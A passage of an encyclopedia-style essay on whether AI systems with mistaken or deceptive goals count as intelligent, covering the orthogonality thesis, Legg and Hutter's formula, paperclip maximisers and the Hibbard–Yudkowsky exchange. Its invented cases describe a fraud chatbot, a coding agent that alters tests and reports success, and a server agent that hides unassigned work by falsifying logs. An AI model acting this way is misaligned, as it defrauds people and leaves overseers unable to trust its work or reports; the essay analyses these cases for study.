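# Whether machines with false or devious goals are intelligent, and what to call them

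## What the dispute is about

Philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent while it pursues a worthless, mistaken or deceitful goal. Some say it can, because how well a system reaches its goals is separate from whether those goals are good. Others say such a machine only seems intelligent and should be called a tool or, if someone uses it to do harm, a weapon. There is no agreed definition of intelligence that would settle the question, as *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) concedes while proposing its own measure.

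Much of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "intelligent". In the narrow sense, it describes only the ability to learn, reason, plan and solve problems, so a skilled swindler or tyrant is intelligent. In the broad sense, it also includes good judgment about which goals to pursue, so a person who uses great talent for a foolish or cruel project shows some lack of intelligence.

In *Speculations on the Role of Successful Intelligence in Solving Contemporary World Problems* (2018), the psychologist Robert Sternberg remarked that conventional intelligence serves bad ends as well as good ones, citing Hitler and Stalin alongside Mandela and King. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (2019), he considered describing people who act against their own biological interests as intelligent but unwise, foolish or "toxic". In his own theory he preferred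 to include wisdom in intelligence, so that people who work to ruin the environment for themselves and their descendants count as less intelligent. The two descriptions agree on all the facts about these people and differ only on whether wisdom is part of intelligence.

Writers on AI often define intelligence narrowly. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) treats intelligence as the capacity for optimisation (the search for the best way to reach a goal) and wisdom as what governs that search. The paper considers the obvious objection that a truly intelligent agent would look far ahead, consider the people affected and avoid irreversible losses, since all of these affect its chances of reaching any goal. It replies that engineers must build wisdom in and cannot expect it to follow from ability, though it admits that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom is not sharp. Stuart Armstrong also separates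 ability from goals, but in *Arguing orthogonality published form* he complains that "intelligence" has too many connotations and suggests "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" instead.

Ordinary speech gives the wide use some support, but less than its defenders might hope. In *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023) asked roughly 400 people in the United States, aged 18 to 32, what being intelligent meant to them. The respondents described intelligence as many-sided and linked it to problem-solving, with most weight on knowledge. The paper also describes an earlier study by Sternberg and others, which sorted the behaviour that lay people call intelligent into problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, a study in a Kenyan village, found four Luo concepts that appear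 to form two groups, one cognitive and one social and emotional. In *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, Oppong (2020) reports that African languages have no exact equivalent of the English word. The nearest Akan term he discusses, *nyansa*, covers both the ability to work out how to succeed in life and reflection on the principles that underlie human life.

Many people clearly mean more by intelligence than a test of reasoning would measure, but they may still call a wicked person intelligent. Social competence, for example, is as useful to a swindler as to a nurse. *Nyansa* comes closer to good judgment about which goals to pursue, but it is usually translated as "wisdom", so a defender of the narrow use of "intelligence" can accept everything Oppong reports and say that it describes wisdom.

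### Goals, false goals and devious goals

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) draws the same distinction but calls final goals "terminal", and adds that an instrumental goal takes its value from whatever it helps to achieve. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the example of people who fill in tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they care about, though they have no inner drive to do so. The same goal can be instrumental for one person and final for another. For example, a shopper wants money in order to buy things, while a miser wants it for its own sake.

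A machine's goal can be hard to identify. It may be vague, or it may never have been stated explicitly, in which case observers infer it from behaviour, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out. An AI system's "goal" might mean the instruction a user typed, the measure on which developers trained it, or the outcome its behaviour actually tends towards, and these can differ. Some deny that present systems have goals of their own in any strong sense. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take their goals from their users' prompts and have no independent drive towards anything.

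People call a machine's goal "false" in two senses, and arguments go wrong when they switch between them. A goal may be *unintended*, meaning that it is not what the makers or users meant. Heylighen illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot that he also wanted to eat and to embrace his family. A goal may also be *misguided*, meaning that it rests on a mistake about what is worth pursuing, even if someone intended it. In an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagined a machine that brings about a world people might now judge desirable, but that world is a "false utopia" because it has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

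Either kind of falsity can occur alone. The machine in Bostrom's false utopia may do exactly what its makers intended. If a gang builds a chatbot to cheat pensioners, and a fault in training makes it warn them instead, its goal is unintended but hardly misguided. A critic who thinks false goals count against intelligence therefore has to say which kind counts. Missing what someone meant looks like a failure of understanding, whereas pursuing a worthless goal that someone did intend looks more like a failure of judgement or values.

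A devious goal involves misleading people. The system may mislead outsiders on behalf of its owner, as a fraudster's chatbot does, or it may mislead the owner. This difference matters to whether the goal is also false, because the owner wants the first kind of goal but normally doesn't intend the second.

Devious goals differ from devious means to an ordinary goal. An agent told to find a cheap flight might invent a bereavement to get a discount from the airline. Its goal is harmless, and only its method is dishonest. Poker players and the organisers of surprise parties also mislead people, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. Whether something counts as a goal or a means also depends on whose point of view one takes. When a gang builds a chatbot to deceive pensioners, the deception is the chatbot's assigned goal but only a means for the gang to get money.

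### Three cases and a thought experiment

Three invented cases show how these distinctions work in practice.

Case A is a chatbot that criminals build to defraud people. Posing as a bank's security department, it writes to strangers, adjusts its tone to each of them, answers their doubts and persuades some of them to transfer their savings. Its goal is false only in the sense of misguided, and only to someone who thinks defrauding people is not worth doing. The goal is not false in the sense of unintended, because the chatbot does what its makers meant it to do. The goal is devious because the chatbot deceives people on its owner's behalf.

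Case B is a coding agent, a system that writes and edits software. A programmer tells it to make a program pass its tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether the program behaves as it should. The agent leaves the fault in the program and alters the tests so that they pass, which follows the words of the instruction but defeats its purpose. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Heylighen compares it to teaching to the test, where teachers raise exam scores instead of understanding. The agent's goal is false in the sense of unintended. The goal need not be devious, but if the agent then reports success without saying how it got there, it has used devious means. We also can't tell from this description alone whether the agent misunderstood what the programmer wanted or understood it and took a shortcut.

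Case C is an agent that conceals from its operator what it is doing. For example, an agent that manages a company's servers might run work nobody assigned and leave it out of its activity logs. If the hidden work serves an end the operator would reject, the agent's goal is devious toward the operator. But if the work is an extra backup, made to keep the service running as the operator asked and hidden because the operator would veto the expense, the goal is ordinary and only the means are devious. From outside, the falsified logs could look identical in both cases.

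Here, words such as "conceal" and "report" describe a system's behaviour without assuming that it has intentions like a person's. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, regards all talk of an AI's goals and beliefs as a convenient shorthand that attributes to the program meanings that exist in the programmer's mind. He allows that a program might one day have intentions of its own.

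The standard thought experiment is the paperclip maximiser. In his 2003 paper Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best human minds in practically every field, whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. AI Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the entry, many readers suppose that humans gave the machine the wrong goal, but Yudkowsky has said he meant that they gave it some other goal and that its internal workings settled on an arbitrary one. The entry grants that the result "may seem more like super-stupidity than super-intelligence", but answers that it would be stupidity only in a being with human values. Heylighen cites several critics who think that such a machine shows hardly any sign of intelligence.

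### Agents, tools, weapons and pseudo-intelligence

In the sense most common in AI research, an agent is a system that selects actions according to a goal. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) describes an agent as an entity that can observe its environment and act to achieve its goals, and notes a second usage in which an agent performs tasks on a user's behalf. Neither definition requires much of an inner life. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), developers can turn a language model into an agent without training it specially for the role, by surrounding it with suitable software and stating the goal in its input at each step.

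Philosophers often require more of an agent, and they dispute whether it must have beliefs, desires or responsibility. Responsibility is the most demanding of these. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, summarise the usual conditions for human responsibility. One concerns what the person should have known when acting, and the other concerns whether the person could respond to reasons for and against the act, including moral reasons. The coding agent in Case B is an agent in the engineers' sense, but it is much less clear whether it meets conditions of this kind.

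A tool is an artefact that serves the purposes of a user. Bruiger contrasts it with a tool-user, which has its own purposes, and places neural networks (the technology behind current AI) in an ambiguous zone between the two because their builders can no longer trace how they operate. Bostrom, in the paperclip paper, warned against thinking of a general superintelligence as a "mere tool", since it could take the initiative and make its own plans. But calling a machine a tool does not by itself imply that it is not intelligent. Molina calls intelligent systems a type of tool and, in the same paper, describes them as agents.

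A weapon is an artefact that someone designs or uses to cause harm. A kitchen knife becomes a weapon when somebody attacks with it, even though it was not designed as one. A faulty boiler that explodes is not a weapon, because nobody designed or used it to cause harm. The chatbot in Case A easily fits this definition, but the coding agent in Case B does not, because nobody intends whatever damage the untested program does. The agent in Case C is hard to call either a weapon or a tool, since no one is using it against the operator, and it is at best a poor tool while it works against the operator's purposes.

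"Pseudo-intelligent" ordinarily means seeming intelligent without being so. ELIZA, a simple conversation program of the 1960s, is a fair example, and Bostrom mentions it as a very dumb system to which people nonetheless ascribe a mind. The fraudulent chatbot in Case A, however, may have real skill at reading its victims and answering their doubts. If so, it can correctly be called pseudo-intelligent only if real intelligence requires something besides skill, such as understanding, judgement about ends, or purposes of one's own.

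Whether a machine is conscious is a separate question from whether it is intelligent. Bruiger distinguishes consciousness as a capacity that others can observe in behaviour from consciousness as felt experience, and people who ask whether a machine is "really" intelligent usually have felt experience in mind. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* treats the objection that a machine without felt experience isn't really intelligent as confusing two subjects. Bostrom, in a definition of superintelligence that Müller and Cannon quote, also takes no side on machine experience, because he is concerned with what such a machine would do. He allows, though, that experience might matter greatly for some moral questions. Bruiger is less sure that intelligence and consciousness can be separated, and thinks it unclear how far a machine could meet the criteria for general intelligence without being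 conscious. Still, the victims in Case A lose the same money whether or not the chatbot feels anything, and people can argue about its intelligence without first settling whether it does.

### The four positions

Four positions have formed around these cases.

- On the instrumental view, intelligence is the ability to reach goals, whatever the goals are, so that more or less any level of it can go with more or less any final goal (Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis").
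- Others hold that intelligence extends to the goals themselves, either because an intelligent system would grasp what people meant by an instruction or because it would examine its goals and give up those not worth having.
- Those who look first at the people who build and use these systems hold that a machine with false or devious goals is a tool or a weapon and at best pseudo-intelligent, a concern with wording that also runs through the argument in 2026 over calling AI systems "rogue".
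- A more sceptical group holds that whether such a machine counts as intelligent depends on the test one applies to it.

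## The view that intelligence is skill at reaching any goal

According to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces this definition to the theory of rational choice that also underlies modern economics. When AI began as a field in the 1940s and 1950s, some researchers tried to imitate human thought, but the field came to define intelligence as rationality. In what Russell calls the "standard model", people specify an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it.

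This definition does not require the objective to be good. In an essay for the website Edge, Russell points out that a machine may be more skilled at making decisions without making better ones, because it maximises whatever quantity people give it, and they may have chosen the wrong quantity.

Bostrom also uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean something more demanding by it. His example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still plan very well and so be highly intelligent. He prefers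 this narrower meaning of "intelligence" because he wants to predict what machines would do, and a machine with unreasonable preferences could still be very powerful.

### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007) expressed this idea mathematically in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts and looked for common features. Most of the definitions describe an individual that acts in surroundings it does not fully know and succeeds or fails at some unspecified goal. One came from Sternberg, who in a 2003 interview described successful intelligence as skill in achieving whatever a person wants in life within their society and culture. This definition is hard to reconcile with his later view that people who ruin their own environment count as less intelligent. Legg and Hutter summarize the definitions by saying that intelligence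 "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

Testing a machine in this way requires conveying the goal to it, but the machine may not understand language. Legg and Hutter solve this as animal trainers do, by rewarding the right behaviour. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The environment determines what earns a reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

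They then define the agent's "universal intelligence" as follows:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which is a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1.
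- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the final score. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.
- Σ (sigma) means that we add up the results over every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. Legg and Hutter give the example of a test question asking for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58. Test-setters mark 10 as correct, which suggests that they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic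 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simple environments more weight.

The formula defines intelligence but is not a usable test, because no computer program can calculate K exactly for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the formula. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, so the choice of language can change which of two agents scores higher.

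To see how the sum works, suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 1 bit and 2 bits, so that their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. One agent earns 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.6 in the other. Its score is (1/2 × 0.8) + (1/4 × 0.6) = 0.55, out of a possible 0.75. A second agent earns 0.1 and 0.2, so it scores (1/2 × 0.1) + (1/4 × 0.2) = 0.10.

Suppose the second agent gets so little reward because it has a goal of its own. The environments reward solving puzzles, but the agent spends its moves arranging the pieces into patterns. Even if it does this with great skill and foresight, the formula counts only the reward.

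### Whose goals count

Reaching a machine's own goals and doing well on a tester's goals are therefore different definitions of intelligence. Russell's definition refers to the machine's own objectives. In the standard model, this difference doesn't matter as long as the machine has the objective people meant to give it. Legg and Hutter's formula uses the tester's goals, so a system with a private goal can score low even if it is very good at reaching that goal.

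Legg and Hutter acknowledge part of this problem. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly, but they put the rewards in the environment because it was simpler. They also note that the framework would be meaningless if an agent had complete control over its rewards, since it could always give itself the maximum.

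A score can also be too high, as with the coding agent in Case B. If the environment gives a reward whenever the program passes its tests, the agent gets a full score by altering the tests.

A private goal doesn't have to lower the score either. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference website, points out that a paperclip maximiser could do scientific research or pretend to be nice as long as this led to more paperclips. It might get an excellent score from a tester whose goals it didn't share. So a skilled agent may score low, or may score high without having the goal the tester intended.

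Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, extended the formula to include punishments. Rewards in their version run from −1 to 1, and an agent that reliably brings punishment on itself can score below zero. Each agent has a "dual", which behaves as the original would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa. Each environment has a mirror image in which every reward changes sign, and there the dual earns the negative of what the original agent earns in the original environment. If every environment is as complex as its mirror image, both carry the same weight, and the dual's overall score is the negative of the original's, so the dual of an agent that scores 0.55 scores −0.55.

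Under the same condition, an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly zero. Changing the sign of the rewards does not change its behavior, so it is its own dual, and its score must equal its own negative. Alexander and Hutter give the example of an agent that repeats one action forever. It loses as much in the environment with the signs reversed as it gains by luck in the original. Their proof covers every agent whose actions do not depend on rewards, however well it plans for something else. A brilliant paperclip maker that ignored the tester's rewards would therefore get the same score as the agent that repeats one action.

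Alexander and Hutter also consider dropping the minus sign, so that −0.55 would count as 0.55. They compare an agent with a negative score to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-false test. This is as hard as getting every question right, so perhaps the person knew the answers and meant to fail. They quote a similar remark by Socrates, that an ignorant liar would sometimes tell the truth by accident, whereas someone who knew the truth could lie consistently. They say that dropping the sign would fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis better, but they treat both versions as equally valid measures of different things. Dropping the sign gives credit to an agent that seeks punishment, but the paperclip maker that ignores the rewards still scores zero.

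### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about agents that pursue goals of their own. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, on which nearly every point represents a possible agent. One superintelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. An equally intelligent agent might want only to calculate more digits of pi.

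Bostrom says "more or less" any goal because he accepts some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A system may also need some intelligence to count as having a goal, since the goal has to be connected to how the system makes decisions. A machine that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is truly good and then want to pursue it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have replied that a belief about what is good cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Hume's view supports Bostrom's position, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if beliefs can motivate on their own, he says, an agent might have some other desire strong enough to override them, or might become highly intelligent without ever acquiring those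 beliefs.

Bostrom also argues that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine might lack the faculty needed to understand them fully and still plan superbly. This reply works because he defines intelligence as skill in planning and prediction. Someone who uses the word more broadly could answer that failing to understand facts this important is itself a lack of intelligence. Müller and Cannon similarly object that a generally intelligent agent could also think about its goals.

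A capable agent also has a reason to keep its goals. Arbital compares this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he doesn't want people to be killed and expects that he would kill them if he took it. In the same way, a paperclip maximiser would expect fewer paperclips if it came to care about something else. Bostrom allows exceptions here too. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others would trust it enough to make deals, or it might have started with the goal of becoming more compassionate.

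*Architectural Wisdom* uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that wisdom is more than a large amount of intelligence, on the grounds that the thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. But someone who thinks intelligence does bring wisdom can accept that reasoning and conclude that the thesis is false. The argument therefore persuades only people who have other grounds for believing the thesis.

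### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong offers such grounds in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He first concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. For example, an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay efficient, and it is hard to see how it could have become efficient at all. He therefore leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also leaves out goals that are too complicated to use, such as one the agent would need twenty years to look up each time. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

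Armstrong's argument has three steps. The first is about which agents could exist. He starts with AIXI, Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but in theory it works with any reward signal, so we can give it any goal we can measure. Armstrong then imagines a similar super-agent, also impossible to build, whose task is to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the super-agent can succeed, such a machine is possible.

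Someone who denies this has to say that there is some goal for which no efficient machine could ever exist. Armstrong points out that a human society determined to design such a machine would then have to fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. It would also have to fail if it pursued the goal directly, without building a machine, which Armstrong finds especially hard to believe given what we know about people. These consequences make the denial look implausible, but they do not refute it, because the two sides disagree about whether the imaginary super-agent would succeed.

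The second step concerns machines of roughly human ability that people could build. Some designs contain an explicit utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and engineers could replace one formula with another. Many other designs, including neural networks, have no separate formula. Armstrong points to the variety of human goals to argue that these designs could also have many goals. Humans have included saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists, and a machine that copied a person's brain would presumably share that person's goals. He thinks engineers could widen the range by combining and modifying algorithms. The human examples are good evidence that intelligence is compatible with many goals, but weaker evidence about goals that no human has had.

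The third step extends the conclusion to superintelligent machines that people might build, either directly or through earlier machines. Someone who rejects this step might have to say that an agent with a certain goal could build a superintelligence but not one that shared its goal. Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, not to have proved it. For those machines, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence places very few limits on what an agent's goals could be.

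### Paid to make paperclips

Arbital gives a simpler argument. Suppose aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. We would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for a plan that produced a lot. We would also remember to eat, and we would do scientific research if it helped us make more. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same questions and find the same answers, so its different motive need not affect its skill.

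Critics could object that if the number of possible minds shows that some highly intelligent ones want paperclips above all else, it might also show that some believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital accepts that the number of possible minds is weak evidence for this reason. The argument from payment relies on a difference between the two cases. A desire for paperclips need not stop an agent from correctly predicting what its actions will do, but a false belief about arithmetic would spoil its calculations.

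The argument leaves out a difference between paid and unpaid agents. Someone who makes paperclips for money has other goals and can stop when the money is no longer worth the trouble, but the unpaid agent has to keep wanting paperclips while it learns more about itself and the world. Arbital acknowledges that the thesis would be in doubt if this were especially difficult. For instance, an agent might be able to keep such a goal only if some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless the goal was, and the defect might make it less intelligent. The case of Gandhi and the pill suggests that no such defect is necessary.

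Even if the paperclip maker is possible, a philosopher could define intelligence so that only agents with reasonable goals have it. Arbital replies that a machine that could build a shell around a star to capture its energy would be just as powerful whatever we called it. This is a good reason to take the machine seriously, but it leaves open whether "intelligent" is the right word for it.

### Possible and likely

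The arguments above are about which goals an intelligent machine could have, and they don't show how likely any of those goals are. People sometimes mistake the orthogonality thesis for a prediction that intelligent machines will probably have strange or harmful goals, partly because the word "orthogonal" can suggest that two things are unrelated in practice.

How likely such machines are depends on who builds them and how. Armstrong expects particular teams to build the first AIs with particular goals in mind, and he says the orthogonality thesis serves them mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. If developers mostly want helpful machines and know how to make them, nearly all of the most capable machines might be helpful, and the thesis would still be true. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than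 one with human-like values, but the thesis does not imply this claim about engineering.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) considers the claim that agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power. It concludes that if this is true, and if intelligence does not guarantee any particular goal, then before deploying a capable agent we should not be extremely confident that it won't seek power. This conclusion is suitably limited, and much weaker than claiming that the agent probably will seek power.

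Heylighen thinks the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic because it completely separates intelligence from values. He argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped living things survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a reason to expect intelligence and values to be linked in animals, and perhaps in machines that develop similarly, but it does not show that engineers could never separate them.

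The AI researcher Paul Christiano also had doubts about the possibility claim. In comments on the Arbital entry, he thought that 99% confidence in it was much too high, even if the thesis allowed agents with unusual goals to be only half as efficient as others, though he would then call it "very likely". He also suggested that if the thesis failed for some goal, that goal was more likely to be human values than paperclips, because it might be harder to build a powerful machine that reliably kept human values. If he is right, a failure of the thesis would count against the hope that intelligence will make machines kind.

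### Thermostats and chess programs

If intelligence is skill at reaching goals, a thermostat seems to have some intelligence. Armstrong suggests, as an informal test, that a system has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. A thermostat passes this test because it brings a cold room and a hot room to the same temperature. It also does well by Russell's definition, because we can expect its actions to achieve its objective. Many people would take this as proof that something is wrong with the definition.

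Defenders of the instrumental view usually reply that intelligence comes in degrees and depends on how many different things a system can do. In *Responsible AI*, Russell pairs his definition with the aim of building machines that can quickly learn to behave well in any task environment. A thermostat can do only one simple thing and cannot even learn to heat a different kind of building, so any intelligence it has is tiny.

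Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer. It earns a lot of reward in chess, but chess is fairly complex and so has a small weight in their formula, and Deep Blue does badly in almost every other environment. They conclude that it has less universal intelligence than a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats the best one. They add that if the rules of chess changed, the champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

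*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* also treats intelligence as a matter of degree, but measures it by comparing the number of independent outputs a system can produce with the length of its description. Rocks and rivers score close to zero, and a single logic gate, a basic switch in a computer, gets a low but definite value. A system "knows" a subject only if a fixed set of instructions can handle an unlimited range of cases. A short program that can multiply numbers of any length knows multiplication in this sense, but a printed table of answers does not.

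The two approaches lead to different conclusions about a machine, imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter say they don't care how a machine works inside as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* attributes almost no intelligence to the table, because the table needs a separate entry for every conversation. So people who agree that goals are irrelevant to intelligence can still disagree about whether a successful machine is intelligent.

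Saying that intelligence comes in degrees also doesn't settle how much of this ability a machine needs before we call it intelligent. A defender of the instrumental view can say that a thermostat has a trace of intelligence without being intelligent in the ordinary sense, just as a short person has some height without being tall. The fraudulent chatbot in Case A is much more plausibly intelligent in that sense, because it can persuade many different people and answer doubts that its makers did not foresee. On this view, how intelligent it is depends on how well it would do at other tasks, and its goal of stealing people's savings makes no difference.

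## The view that pursuing a misread goal shows a lack of understanding

Some critics of the instrumental view focus on machines that fail to do what their makers or users meant. They argue that a machine that gets a simple request disastrously wrong can't have understood it, and that "superhuman intelligence" is the wrong name for what it has. This criticism covers only goals that are false in the sense of unintended, so it doesn't apply to the fraudulent chatbot in Case A, which does what its makers want.

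### The missing common sense

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made this argument in a 2019 newspaper article, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*. She starts with Russell's example of a superintelligent climate control system that is told to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides to do it by reducing the human population to zero. Russell uses the example to warn against giving machines the wrong objective, but Mitchell thinks it shows a confused idea of intelligence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes being far better than people at "general wisdom and social skills". The climate system is supposed to meet this definition, yet it lacks the common sense to see that people who want less carbon dioxide also want to stay alive.

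In February 2021 Mitchell and Russell debated on the Munk Debates podcast episode *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*, with Russell for the motion and Mitchell against. Mitchell said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we meant even when our instructions were incomplete. She argued that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to credit it with superhuman intelligence. Russell replied that a powerful machine could have goals that were good or bad for people, and that it is very hard to write down everything we mean by "good" as a single objective. According to a summary by the Computing Community Consortium, he compared King Midas's wish to the objective of maximizing clicks on a web page, which gives no weight to the rest of the world.

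Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "intelligence". By Russell's definition, the machine that burns up the universe is very intelligent. Mitchell uses the word for something that includes common sense. But she also makes a claim about which machines could exist, and choosing a definition can't settle whether that claim is true.

Mitchell develops this claim in *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a 2022 column in Quanta Magazine. She accepts that existing machines often misinterpret what we want. One programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, so he connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished collisions of the front bumper. The vacuum cleaner started driving backwards. Mitchell doubts that a machine that surpassed people at every cognitive task could still make this kind of mistake. In humans, she says, intelligence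 is bound up with goals, values, a sense of self and a social environment. She expects that a generally intelligent machine would likewise develop its goals through a social and cultural upbringing, and that engineers could not simply insert them.

In the 2019 article Mitchell also borrows an idea from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who suggested that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. People can't directly use their neurons to add up a grocery bill, and the thinking part of a machine might have no access to its fast circuits either. We therefore shouldn't assume that a machine could gain the flexibility of human thought and keep all the advantages of a computer. This is a fair warning about speed and precision, but it has little bearing on goals, and a thinking machine could presumably use a calculator, as people do.

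Mitchell argues that a machine with so much ability would know what people meant, and that its goals would develop along with its abilities, so that common sense and social judgement would restrain how it pursued them. She believes that general intelligence can't be separated from our supposed shortcomings, but says, "I can't prove it". The evidence comes from people, who acquired their intelligence and values together, and it is uncertain how far it applies to machines with a different history. Even some people with a social upbringing become skilled swindlers. If Mitchell is right about how goals develop, we should expect a very intelligent machine to have recognisably human goals, which is somewhat reassuring about the climate machine but doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

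### Smiling faces

Researchers had already spent years arguing over a similar example. In a 2001 column, *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proposed a way to make intelligent machines love people. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as basic values, so that human happiness would act as a reward.

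Yudkowsky objected in a May 2003 message, which Hibbard (2003) quotes in his reply, that a machine could satisfy such values with quintillions of tiny mannequins. The design would seem to work until the machine had the power to replace people with mannequins. In a later chapter, which he circulated in draft in 2006, he changed the mannequins to smiley faces. A neural network that had learned to distinguish photographs of smiling people from photographs of frowning ones might also classify a microscopic drawing of a smiley face as a smile. A superintelligence that valued whatever the network classified as a smile might then cover the galaxy with such drawings.

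Hibbard (2006) answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. In the emails that followed, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky was relying on the failures of primitive neural networks, which Hibbard had never proposed to use. Yudkowsky replied that the problem applied to learning from examples and rewards in general. Hibbard then asked whether Yudkowsky meant a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. In his next email, Yudkowsky argued that even a network the size of a planet would make the same mistake if it learned from the same examples. If every example of happiness is a photograph of a smiling person, the photographs don't show whether the smile or the happiness behind it matters, and a bigger network gets no more information from them.

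Hibbard's question was the right one, because two parts of the machine in the example could treat a smiley face differently. Its general knowledge of the world, which it needs in order to control a galaxy, would surely let it distinguish a drawing from a person. Its values, however, come from a recogniser that engineers trained earlier. If that recogniser responds to drawings, the machine can correctly identify them as drawings and still have a reason to make more of them.

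Hibbard's solution was to let the recogniser keep learning, so that it would improve along with the rest of the machine. That would deal with the drawings, but Yudkowsky later pointed out that a machine with a perfect recogniser of smiling human faces would still try to produce as many of them as it could. A better recogniser helps only if it recognises the right thing. Hibbard had moved away from facial expressions by 2008. He describes the goal in a 2012 note, which also admits an error in his original column, as the long-term life satisfaction of other minds, which the machine would learn to recognise in people.

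### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) sides with Hibbard and tries to show that the machines in these stories contradict themselves. The title refers to an AI that pursues its goal of maximising human pleasure by putting everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in its reward system. In a related story, the machine alters people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore says most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this as the way to universal happiness, so he finds it odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

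His argument has five steps.

1. The machine is so intelligent that nobody can stop it, so it must reason well about practically everything, including itself.
2. It therefore knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts may not fit the world neatly, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut some searches short because its resources are limited.
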